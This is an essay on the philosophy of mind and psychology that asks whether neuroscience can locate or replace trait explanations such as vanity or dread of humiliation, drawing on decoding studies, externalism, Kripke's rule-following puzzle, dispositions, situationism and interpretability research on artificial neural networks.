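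The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguished between a mental state's core realiser and its total realiser. The core realiser is the part that typically produces the state's effects, while the total realiser also includes the other conditions the core needs to have those effects. The same core realiser can serve different traits in brains where those other conditions differ, but the same total realiser can't, because it includes those conditions.

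### Telling one motive for giving from another

Grit Hein and colleagues (2016) tested whether connections between brain regions could reveal a motive that activity in those regions did not. They gave two groups different motives for the same generous act. Eighteen people watched a partner receive painful shocks, which should have made them feel empathy. Another sixteen had a partner who gave up money to spare them shocks, which should have made them want to return the favour. In a scanner, everyone then repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Both groups gave more often to this partner than to a neutral one, and by about the same amount, so the increase in giving didn't reveal the motive.

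The researchers found no region whose activity differed significantly between the two kinds of generosity. They also trained a computer program to predict people's motives from activity in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum. It was right 55 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They then estimated how strongly each of these regions influenced the others during generous choices. Using these estimates, the program was right in 68 per cent of cases, all involving people whose scans had not been used to train it. The biggest difference was in the influence of the insula on the striatum, which was positive when people were returning a favour and slightly negative when they were acting from empathy.

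With only the three most informative connections, the program's accuracy rose to 77 per cent. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the connections using results from the same people. Predictions from behaviour also improved when the program used how often people gave to the neutral partner as well as how much their giving had increased. They were then right 64 per cent of the time, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding the corresponding information about connections raised the scan-based accuracy to 83 per cent.

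These percentages are easy to overinterpret. The Psychologist's *Mind wide open* (2016) points out that the program had only two motives to choose from, so it would have been right half the time by guessing. If it was equally accurate for both motives, an accuracy of 68 per cent would turn even odds into about 2.2 to 1. This is roughly as strong as the evidence that activity in Broca's area provides about language.

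The program may also have detected people's liking for their partner instead of a wish to repay him. People who had received a favour liked their partner more than the neutral one, and the more they liked him, the more strongly the insula seemed to influence the striatum. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, adds that programs of this kind contain no information about the direction of causation. Even a program that always guessed correctly would not show that these connections made anyone give. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), there was then little evidence that such programs worked in new laboratories, tasks and groups of people.

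The program could not have identified the benefactor's motive. The Psychologist mentions the wish to improve one's public image as another reason for giving, but Hein and colleagues didn't test it. If they had scanned the benefactor, the program would have classified his gift as empathy or repayment, because those were its only options. He may also have had several motives at once. Saulin, Horn and Hein (2021) designed an experiment for such cases, in which people made the same choices from either one motive or several at once. Even a program that recognised every motive for a gift would not show whether the donor had a *trait*. Hein and colleagues created their motives in the laboratory, and an ordinarily modest man might want to impress people on one occasion.

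Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, studied emotions closer to the murderer's. They told people in a scanner that if they misjudged the number of dots on a screen, someone else would get an electric shock. After each mistake, people could compensate this person, who did not actually exist, with up to ten tokens, worth five yuan in all. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and how many other players had made the same mistake. Afterwards, people rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt. Stronger shocks increased guilt more than shame, while having fewer others to share the blame increased shame more than guilt. Guilt was also more closely linked than shame to how much people paid.

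Zhu and colleagues conclude that compensation from guilt and compensation from shame have "distinct neural substrates", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Activity in several areas was significantly related to compensation from one emotion and not the other, which doesn't show that the two relations differ. When the researchers compared them directly, the strongest candidate, an area in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). They didn't try to tell from a scan whether a particular payment came from guilt or from shame. They also found no brain activity associated with people's general proneness to shame, as measured by a questionnaire, but with only 42 people they could easily have missed a weak association.

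Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a region's activity means different things depending on the rest of the brain. Neither is evidence that two people could have exactly the same brain state but different motives. If a program can't distinguish two motives, the difference may lie in something the scanner doesn't measure.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Externalists hold that a person's surroundings and history help determine what their mental states are about. If they are right, two people with physically identical bodies could have different mental states. This is consistent with supervenience as long as the physical facts include facts about the world around them.

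Hilary Putnam introduced the most famous example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the rivers and taps is a compound Putnam calls XYZ instead of H₂O, but everything else is the same as on Earth. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar had a double on Twin Earth whose brain was in the same state as his. When they said "water", Oscar was referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ. So what a word refers to can depend on something outside the speaker. The example works equally well with a metal, which avoids the objection that the double can't be an exact copy because human bodies are full of water.

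Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words. Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), made a similar argument about beliefs, based on how other people use words rather than on chemistry. In his example, a patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong.

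Burge then asks us to imagine that the patient's body and everything that has happened to it are the same, but that doctors and other speakers use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community, the patient says the same words to his doctor and is right. Nobody there has our concept of arthritis, so he can't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his words express a different belief. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from how the people around him use the word.

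Critics have replied that the first patient is wrong only about a word, because he thinks "arthritis" is the name for the pain he has. Burge answers that the patient himself would say he had been wrong about his thigh, not about a word. Other philosophers accept that the two patients' beliefs differ but deny that this matters to psychology, since both worry about the same leg and go to the doctor for what seems to be the same reason. For a time, Jerry Fodor argued that psychologists should explain behaviour by "narrow content", meaning whatever the beliefs of such doubles have in common.

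### Whether a wish to impress depends on the surroundings

We can use Burge's method to produce a small difference in what the benefactor wants. Suppose he wants people to think of him as a philanthropist, but only half understands the word. In his community it applies to people who give money away. In another community it also applies to people who lend money to hospitals at interest, though by chance he would never have heard anyone use it that way. In each community he would want people to call him a "philanthropist", but what he wanted them to believe about him would differ slightly. He would still make the same pledge in front of the same sort of audience, and nobody would call him vain in only one of the communities.

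The argument about traits needs a much bigger difference, such as that between a dread of humiliation and loyalty to the family name. But these traits would lead people to act differently in the same situation. If a stranger slandered a man's dead father in a town where nobody knew either of them, a loyal son would be furious, while a man who only feared ridicule might not care. If physical causes determine what the body does, physical duplicates in the same situation would make the same movements, so they can't differ in this way. The usual examples of externalism are convincing partly because the duplicates would behave alike if they changed places.

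Externalism is more convincing for traits that concern a particular person or depend on a particular past. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of him. Davidson held that this creature would at first have no thoughts, because it had never learned anything. If a similar accident produced a copy of the loyal son, the copy would have no father to be loyal to. It is less clear whether a copy of the murderer would dread humiliation. Davidson's view implies that it would not, but it would lie, leave or attack whenever the murderer would. We attribute traits largely to predict and explain such conduct, so it seems better to say that the copy has the trait.

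Davidson also warned against concluding too much from externalism. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun burned it, so an identical burn from a lamp isn't sunburn. A doctor who examined only the skin couldn't tell the two apart, but sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a man's loyalty to his family could be a state of his brain even though it counts as loyalty to *them* only because of his history with them.

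### Signing one's name

One could hold fixed only what the benefactor's neurons do during the few seconds his pledge takes. The firing in his motor cortex might be exactly the same if he were signing a birthday card. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that neuroscience cannot replace ordinary explanations that cite reasons, goals and conventions. In one of their examples, a man who writes his name may be signing a cheque, giving an autograph, witnessing a will, practising his signature or forging someone else's. They think no amount of neural knowledge would distinguish these acts, because the differences depend on his intentions and on social and legal conventions.

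Conventions and intentions raise different problems. A signature counts as witnessing a will partly because of the law, which is outside the man's head, so this is another case in which the surroundings matter. But whether he is signing a cheque or practising his signature, in the same room and on the same piece of paper, depends on what he intends. If you told him that the cheque was void, he would ask for another one if he meant to sign it, and keep going if he was only practising. According to supervenience, there must be some physical difference between a man who would ask for another cheque and a man who would keep practising, but it needn't be in the neurons that move his hand.

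Two donors' brains might show the same activity as they sign their cheques, while the strengths of their neural connections differ in a way that would lead one to post a cheque quietly and the other to wait for an audience. Similarly, two spreadsheet cells can both display 100 when one contains a typed number and the other a formula that adds up a column. The computer stores this difference even though the display doesn't show it, and changing a figure in the column changes only the formula's result. A neuroscientist looking for a lasting trait such as vanity should examine the neural connections in any case.

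Bennett and Hacker would still object to the claim that the trait is in the brain. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they describe neural structures as the "vehicle" of a person's abilities. A person needs the structures to have the abilities, but the two are different, because we identify an ability by what it is an ability to do. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had earlier used the example of whisky, where alcohol is the vehicle of the power to intoxicate. By analogy, neuroscientists could find the vehicle of the benefactor's vanity but not his vanity. David Lewis, who treated a disposition as an inner state with a causal role, would say that they had found the vanity itself. Whoever is right, the dispute gives no reason to think that the same vehicle could make one man vain and another modest.

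### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a different kind of doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have misunderstood your own past use of the word "plus". Perhaps you used it to mean *quus*, which works like this:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
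- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All your earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If you meant quus, you should now say 5. The sceptic asks what fact about your behaviour, brain or mind makes it true that you meant plus. If there is no such fact, even a complete description of the physical facts leaves open what you meant.

We can construct a similar puzzle about the benefactor. Suppose he has never attended a dinner with more than 300 guests. Everything he has done fits a disposition to impress people by giving. It also fits a disposition to impress people at dinners with up to 300 guests but to insult the host at larger ones.

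The obvious reply is to appeal to people's dispositions, meaning what they *would* do. You would have said 125 if anyone had asked you before, and the benefactor would pledge at a larger dinner too. Kripke raised three objections to this reply for addition. First, a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, so if dispositions fixed meaning, a man who regularly forgets to carry would mean some other function by "plus", and his answers would be correct. Third, a disposition determines only what you will say, not what you *ought* to say given what you mean by a word.

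Defenders of dispositions answer the first two objections by idealising. They ask what someone would say if he had enough time and memory and nothing interfered. Kripke thought nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would say. Fodor replied that scientists idealise in this way all the time. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space, and physicists can use it without knowing what would happen if such molecules existed.

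The reply is more convincing for traits than for addition, because a trait is a disposition. If the benefactor once gives anonymously, he has acted out of character, but he hasn't made the kind of mistake that someone who adds badly makes. Kripke's third objection therefore has little force against calling him vain. It has more force against claims about what he wants, because a want sets a standard that the world can meet or fail to meet. If he wants the guests' admiration and gets their contempt, his plan has failed, and a list of the movements he is disposed to make doesn't obviously include that standard.

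Two descriptions may also fit all of a person's dispositions equally well. Davidson, who thought that we can attribute attitudes only as parts of a whole, compared rival interpretations of a person to measuring temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A similar question arises when several interpretations fit one circuit in an artificial neural network. Suppose that "he wants admiration" and "he can't bear to be overlooked" agree about everything the benefactor would ever do, say or feel. It is then doubtful that they describe two traits. If they do, and nothing settles which one he has, nothing settles it for his physical duplicate either. Either way, the state they share would have two permissible descriptions, but it wouldn't make one man vain and the other needy.

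A defender of trait-level explanation should be careful about relying on Kripke's sceptic, who finds no fact about what you meant even when he can look directly into your mind. If his argument works, it casts as much doubt on the claim that the benefactor wanted to impress people as on any attempt to find that wish in the benefactor's brain.

### Regions, brains and surroundings

A neuroscientist can locate a trait in one brain region only if that region's state determines whether a person has the trait. This is unlikely to be true of the wish to impress, because what a region contributes to someone's conduct depends on its connections to other regions. Hein and colleagues had to look at several regions together to distinguish even two simple motives. But this doesn't prevent a neuroscientist from locating the wish to impress in the brain as a whole, which includes those connections.

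Only externalism gives a reason to doubt that the state of the whole brain determines which traits someone has. It is a good reason for doubt about loyalty to a particular family, because that trait requires the family to exist. It is a weak reason for doubt about vanity or a dread of ridicule, because changing a man's surroundings while his brain and body stayed the same could not give him the dispositions of a modest or thick-skinned man.

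The other two readings don't prevent anyone from locating a trait in the brain, or even in a region. The signature example rules out finding a trait in a few seconds of activity, but not in connections that last for years. If Kripke's sceptic is right, someone who has known the benefactor all his life and never seen a scan faces just as great a difficulty.

The second premise therefore gives the argument less support than it needs. A neuroscientist who knew the whole state of the murderer's brain might in principle work out that he dreaded humiliation, but the neural description would not itself mention humiliation. She would first have to work out how a man with such a brain would behave among friends, strangers and rivals, and then recognise that pattern of behaviour as a dread of humiliation.

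## Whether traits explain conduct or only summarise it

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep. Explaining conduct by traits may be just as empty. If "he dreads humiliation" means only that the murderer does whatever will spare him humiliation, his friends have described a pattern that includes the killing but haven't explained why he killed. A neural explanation could then replace theirs without any loss of understanding.

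### Opium and its power to cause sleep

Philosophers have turned the joke into an argument that the power to cause sleep can't be a cause of sleep. They reason that a cause and its effect are connected only as a matter of fact, whereas something with the power to cause sleep makes people sleep by definition. Max Kistler replies in *The Material Mind* that this confuses a general statement with a particular one. By definition, opium with this power *generally* puts people to sleep, but it isn't true by definition that the power put a certain smoker to sleep last night. She might have taken caffeine as well and stayed awake, or dozed off for some other reason.

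Similarly, people who dread humiliation tend, by definition, to avoid it. But the murderer might have dreaded humiliation and killed his acquaintance for another reason, such as a debt. His friends are therefore making a real claim when they say "He killed because he dreaded humiliation", since it could be false.

People who explain an action by a trait may not be claiming very much. Kistler points out that when we blame a broken glass's fragility, we imply that the main cause, apart from the fall, lay in the glass. We would not blame fragility if the glass had landed on a mine, because even a sturdy glass would have broken. Similarly, the murderer's friends imply that the threat of exposure would not have made just anyone violent. Molière's doctor tells us about as much when he implies that the opium was responsible and not the warm room. Once we have a neural explanation, a trait is worth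 keeping only if it provides more information than this.

### Three accounts of dispositions

Gilbert Ryle thinks that when we call a glass brittle, we are saying what it would do if struck, not reporting a hidden state that makes it break. He gives the example of a man who passes the salt out of politeness. The man has been polite for years, so his politeness can't be what made him pass the salt at that moment. The cause must be an event, such as hearing his neighbour ask for it. On this view, the threat of exposure caused the killing, and the dread is the fact that such threats regularly affect the killer in this way. The dread was never a cause, so neuroscientists couldn't find a neural cause that competes with it. But Ryle's reason for denying that lasting states are causes is weak. As Kistler says, a steady voltage and the resistance of a wire together determine the current, though neither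 changes.

David Armstrong, like David Lewis, identified a disposition with its physical basis, so a glass's brittleness is its microscopic structure. On this view, the murderer's friends have cited a neural cause without knowing its internal makeup, and a neuroscientist could complete their explanation.

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson defended a third view in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They held that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing. One of their reasons for distinguishing a disposition from its basis was that different glasses can be fragile because of different structures. Fragility is then the property of having some structure or other that makes a thing break when struck, and only the structure causes the breaking. Likewise, the murderer's dread would be the property of having some neural state or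 other that makes him flee ridicule. He really would have the trait, but only the neural state would have caused the blow. The trait might still help to explain the blow, an idea Jackson later developed with Philip Pettit in their account of program explanation.

Kistler rejects the assumption, shared by Armstrong and his critics, that only the microscopic properties of a thing's parts can be causes. He thinks a disposition can be a property of the whole person that is explained by interactions among neurons but isn't identical to any property of the neurons. He therefore has to answer Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which he tries to do later in the book.

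The three accounts differ on whether the dread caused the blow, but all of them require the man to be disposed to respond to threats of humiliation in a characteristic way. Without that disposition, Ryle has no pattern to describe and there is no trait that could have a neural basis.

### Whether a trait is like fragility

A glass can be fragile and never break, but as Alvarez pointed out, nobody counts as generous without having acted generously. Lloyd (2022) argues in *Character and Culture in Social Cognition* that traits are tendencies, and that they include dispositions but are not "mere dispositions". In *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, Fileva allows that a man may secretly envy a friend's success without ever showing it, but she thinks a trait must involve motivation. Someone who always puts more weight on his right side when he walks is consistent, but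 this isn't a character trait because nothing motivates it.

This partly protects traits from Molière's joke. Calling a man violent tells us little more than that he does violent things, but if we know that he dreads humiliation, we know what he is trying to avoid and can work out what else he might do to avoid it.

Fileva also asks whether the motivation has to be a response to reasons. A kind person treats other people's feelings as reasons to act, whereas we don't call someone a coward if a crippling phobia of heights keeps her off a plane. But some traits seem to rest on brute aversions. Homophobic murderers, for example, have cited their disgust in court. Fileva doubts that we can separate traits from phobias by asking whether reasoning can change them, because therapists sometimes reason people out of a fear of flying. The murderer may believe that losing face is worse than prison,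 or he may simply recoil from ridicule as others do from heights. His dread could help explain the killing either way, though we might blame him differently.

### Traits, beliefs and desires

Christian Miller thinks that a trait consists of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. He says that explaining Jones's compassionate acts by calling him compassionate isn't very enlightening unless we can also say what underlies his compassion. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* reverses this order of explanation. In one of its examples, Krista's aggressiveness explains why she tends to believe that it is all right to fight people who tease her, whereas on Miller's view her aggressiveness consists of such tendencies.

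The paper argues that views like Miller's are either circular or fail to fit our ordinary judgements about traits. The murderer, for example, has countless beliefs and desires, and only some belong to his dread of humiliation. If we pick out the ones typical of someone who dreads humiliation, we have used the trait to define itself. But saying that Krista's aggression explains her beliefs about fighting, without saying what aggression is, seems as empty as the claim by Molière's doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

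The paper itself proposes that beliefs and desires are the material of a trait, as clay is the material of a statue, and that the person's goals give them their form. This explains why the murderer's resignations, divorces and lies belong together, since they all protect his standing. Miller could accept much of this by counting that goal as one of the man's desires.

Kristin Andrews argues in *It's in your nature* (2007) that trait words aren't shorthand for beliefs and desires. She cites a study of everyday explanations in which 16 per cent didn't mention the person's reasons. One of her examples is Mary, who is self-centred and so doesn't hold the lift for a colleague. Mary doesn't think she is self-centred, and would say she hadn't noticed him. In another example, a woman wants a long engagement because she is careful and takes things slowly, not because she doubts her fiancé or wants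 more time to assess the relationship. Andrews concludes that we sometimes explain actions by who people are and not by what they think.

These examples show that a trait needn't be a reason the person would give, or something she believes about herself. But it may still involve beliefs or desires. Mary, for example, may be self-centred partly because she cares little about what strangers want. Andrews also cites evidence that most children attribute beliefs to people years before they use traits to predict behaviour, while some children with autism learn to predict behaviour from trait words without coming to understand beliefs. But this is evidence about how people think about traits. A trait could involve beliefs even if people can attribute it without thinking about beliefs, just as children can recognise water long before they learn that it contains hydrogen. Lloyd agrees that attributing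 traits is a distinct skill, but argues that it depends on our ability to attribute mental states.

Andrews suggests that a trait word may refer to a class of behaviours, which makes her position vulnerable to an objection from Owen Flanagan. Flanagan argued that if we say Jack stole some sweets because he is a juvenile delinquent, we only put the theft in a category with his other misdeeds. Andrews answers that citing a trait can explain an act when it gives us additional information. For example, if Sue snaps at a student and a colleague tells the student that she is testy, he learns that he probably did nothing wrong. This seems right, but the information has to be true. If Sue is never short with anyone else, the colleague has misled the student.

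### How consistently people behave

Trait words would often mislead us if people behaved very differently from one situation to the next. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, for example by letting them mark their own tests or handle coins when they thought nobody would check. Children's honesty in one kind of situation correlated at only about 0.2 with their honesty in another. They were more consistent when the situations were nearly the same. Hartshorne and May concluded that children have many specific habits rather than a single trait of honesty.

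John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had to walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference. Questionnaires about their religious outlook didn't predict who would help either.

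Gilbert Harman (1999) concluded from such studies that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in. He argued that people with different traits must be disposed to act differently in the *same* circumstances, and that we often attribute to character what a person's situation made him do. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted that people differ in lasting ways but thought that most of these differences are narrow. A man might be reliably honest with his friends about money but not with employers about his qualifications. On this view, which philosophers call situationism, the murderer might be unable to bear ridicule from a particular set of friends but not care what anyone else thinks of him.

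The seminary study is weaker evidence against traits than it looks. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so they couldn't tell whether the same students would have stopped on other days. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) calculated that the effect of hurry was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, which is larger than 0.2 but still leaves most of the variation between students unexplained. Situationists also often cite a study whose result later researchers failed to find in similar experiments. In that study, Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not found one.

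### Averages and distributions

Seymour Epstein (1979) argued that psychologists had expected too much of single acts. When he asked people to record their feelings and behaviour every day, one day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or more. A single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student's knowledge.

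If any two acts correlate at 0.2, as they roughly did in Hartshorne and May's study, an average of *n* acts should correlate with an average of *n* other acts at 0.2*n*/(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)).

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

So single acts can be weakly correlated even when averages are strongly correlated. As the last column shows, however many acts we have observed, the correlation with one new act can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, which would account for a fifth of the variation between people. A trait of this kind could predict the benefactor's donations over twenty years quite well but be of little use in predicting whether the murderer would attack someone on a particular night.

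Doris objected that Epstein had mainly shown that people are stable over time, not that they behave consistently across different kinds of situation. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) found evidence for this distinction when they observed 63 college students on 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as keeping a tidy room and arriving on time for lectures. Even after they averaged each behaviour over repeated occasions, the different kinds correlated at only about 0.13. With so low a correlation, one would need to observe a large and varied set of behaviours to learn much about how conscientious someone is in general.

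In William Fleeson's studies, people reported several times a day how talkative, hard-working or kind they had just been. Each person's reports varied widely, but their distribution, and especially their average, stayed much the same from week to week. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) combined 15 such studies and found that people's scores on personality questionnaires correlated at between 0.42 and 0.56 with the average of their reports. Both measures are self-reports, so these correlations partly reflect how people see themselves.

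A distribution of states summarises what someone has done, and a summary doesn't cause anything. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme therefore divide a trait into a descriptive part, which is the distribution, and an explanatory part, which includes the goals and interpretations that produce the states. According to *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, they cite a finding that people's momentary goals predicted 50 to 75 per cent of the variance in their states. If this is right, the benefactor's goal of winning admiration explains his pledge, while his lasting vanity explains why he has that goal so often.

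Some recent work compares people's trait scores with what they do rather than what they say they do. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating. In these experiments, people see a random result, such as a coin toss, in private and win money if they report a particular outcome. Nobody can tell who lied, but the researchers can work out how common lying was from the number of wins. People who scored higher on a trait called Honesty-Humility cheated less, and the odds of cheating fell by nearly half with each one-point rise in the score. The questionnaire covers greed and modesty as well as honesty, but it has no questions about coin tosses, so the score predicted behaviour that people hadn't been asked about.

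Christopher Soto (2019) tried to replicate 78 published links between personality traits and life outcomes, such as divorce and success at work. About 87 per cent of his attempts succeeded, though the links were on average about three-quarters as strong as in the original studies. These results count against Harman's more sceptical conclusion. They don't show that every trait word names a real trait, and none of the studies measured a dread of humiliation.

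### What a trait must predict

To find out whether a trait explains someone's conduct, we can ascribe it on the basis of some of his acts and see whether it predicts others better than the circumstances alone or rival traits would. If a prediction fails, we can blame an interfering factor only if there is independent evidence of it. Kistler makes this point about falling bodies, which fall more slowly than the simple law of free fall implies. Physicists can blame the air because they can detect it in other ways. By contrast, the suggestion that phlogiston has negative weight was meant to explain why burning can make things heavier, and there was no independent evidence for it. Similarly, if the benefactor sits through an appeal without pledging, a bank statement showing that he was short of money would let us keep the claim that he is vain, but merely saying that his vanity must have been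 dormant that evening would not.

The murderer's friends knew before the killing that he had left jobs and marriages to escape humiliation. If they were right that he dreaded it, he should mind an insult much less when nobody else hears it, and a quiet, accurate hint about his past should disturb him more than a stranger's shouted abuse. A man who merely had a bad temper would probably be angrier at the shouting. If his former wives and colleagues confirm these predictions, his dread helps to explain why he took the threat of exposure so seriously. It does much less to explain why he killed, because in the past he had always walked out. If the killing had been his friends' only evidence, their explanation would be no better than the doctor's.

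The benefactor's trait is easier to test because he has made many gifts. By Harman's standard, an audience should make more difference to him than to other donors. The hospital could test this by moving its donors' names from the lobby wall to a report that few people read. His gifts should then fall by more than theirs. His vanity should also affect things other than giving, such as how he reacts when another guest gets the applause. If these predictions come true, the hospital's fundraisers will know something about him that they couldn't have learned from a list of his past donations. If they don't, "he gives to impress" may describe the gifts he has already made, but it doesn't explain them.

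## What artificial neural networks show

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, usually called neurons. Researchers can record every unit, or change one connection and run the network again on the same input. Nobody can do either with the murderer's brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by *weights*, adds them up, and passes on a result, its *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. The weights are roughly comparable to the strengths of the connections between a person's neurons, and the activations to the firing of those neurons.

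With this much access, researchers can test directly whether many different internal states can do the same job and whether one internal state can have several correct descriptions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange paradox that people can know every weight in a network and calculate every output without knowing how it solves a problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Someone who thinks neural explanations could replace psychological ones can answer that researchers want higher-level descriptions only because they can't take in a list of a billion weights.

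### A network that compares pairs

Psychologists sometimes show people or animals two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two triangles are therefore like two circles, and a triangle with a square is like a circle with a star, but two triangles are not like a circle with a star. The obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in the first pair, do the same for the second pair, and then compare the two results.

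Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a tiny network that does this. In a simplified version, it has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)
- *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Later units calculate the absolute difference between *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄, and the network outputs yes if it is 0. With the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so only *h*₄ is active, the difference is 1, and the network outputs no.

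To show that the network uses the algorithm, a researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network's internal state. Here, "the first pair matches" corresponds to *h*₁ and *h*₂ being equal. She then runs the network on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, which make *h*₁ equal to 1 and *h*₂ equal to 0, and copies those two activations into the earlier run. The difference is now 0, so the network answers yes. The algorithm would also answer yes if she changed its first result from "matched" to "mismatched", because both pairs would then count as mismatched. If every swap of this kind has the same effect on the network's answer as on the algorithm's, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

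*Ablation* is a cruder test, in which a researcher switches a unit off, often by setting its activation to zero. If she switches off *h*₁, the network makes mistakes only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. She might conclude that *h*₁ belongs to the *circuit*, or subset of units and connections, that compares the first pair.

Even this network has a simple kind of multiple realisation. The first pair counts as mismatched if *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0, or if *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 1. Researchers can still locate the variable, because they can work out its value from the activations. This is a problem for the claim that locating a trait in the brain requires a one-to-one match between the trait and a kind of neural state. For causal abstraction, it is enough that each internal state corresponds to one value of the variable, even if many states correspond to the same value.

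A defender of that claim could reply that *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 in both states, so they have something obvious in common. The states that realise a trait might instead form the kind of mixed list that Fodor kept out of scientific laws.

### Several circuits and several readings

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether two researchers who study the same small network and carefully follow the usual standards must arrive at the same explanation. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that each gave the right answer every time when run without the rest of the network.

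They then tried to label the units in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 sets of labels fitted a circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swaps would agree perfectly with the algorithm. They found 159, and both algorithms fitted.

One unit could have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5.

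The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reliably narrow the explanations to one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

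Each of the 85 circuits *could* produce the answer alone, but this doesn't establish multiple realisation within one network. The circuits overlap and run together, and some may contribute nothing to the answer, just as the murderer's brother, who waited outside in case the murderer lost his nerve, contributed nothing to the killing. Nor do the many labels show that one state realises several things. "AND" and "OR" are both rough descriptions of a unit that passes on 0, 1 or 2, and the later units respond to that number. The unit has one set of causes and effects, which we can divide up in two ways.

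### Twelve neurons and *The Lion King*

Language models are much larger networks that learn to predict the next word in a text. In one demonstration, the company Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. He chose different groups, of 12 neurons each, in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

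Yavuz's questions had two steps. To answer "Scar", for example, a model has to identify the main character of *The Lion King* as Simba and then answer a question about Simba. He asked a model who the main character was, recorded the activations of 12 neurons, and copied them into the model as it answered the two-step question. In 28 of 32 such cases, across three models, this made the model favor the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

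Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results.

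If a model scores two answers almost equally, many different changes could switch its answer, so these results don't establish that several groups of neurons each realise the thought of Simba. Yavuz also found that copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so some of the effect came from disrupting the original calculation.

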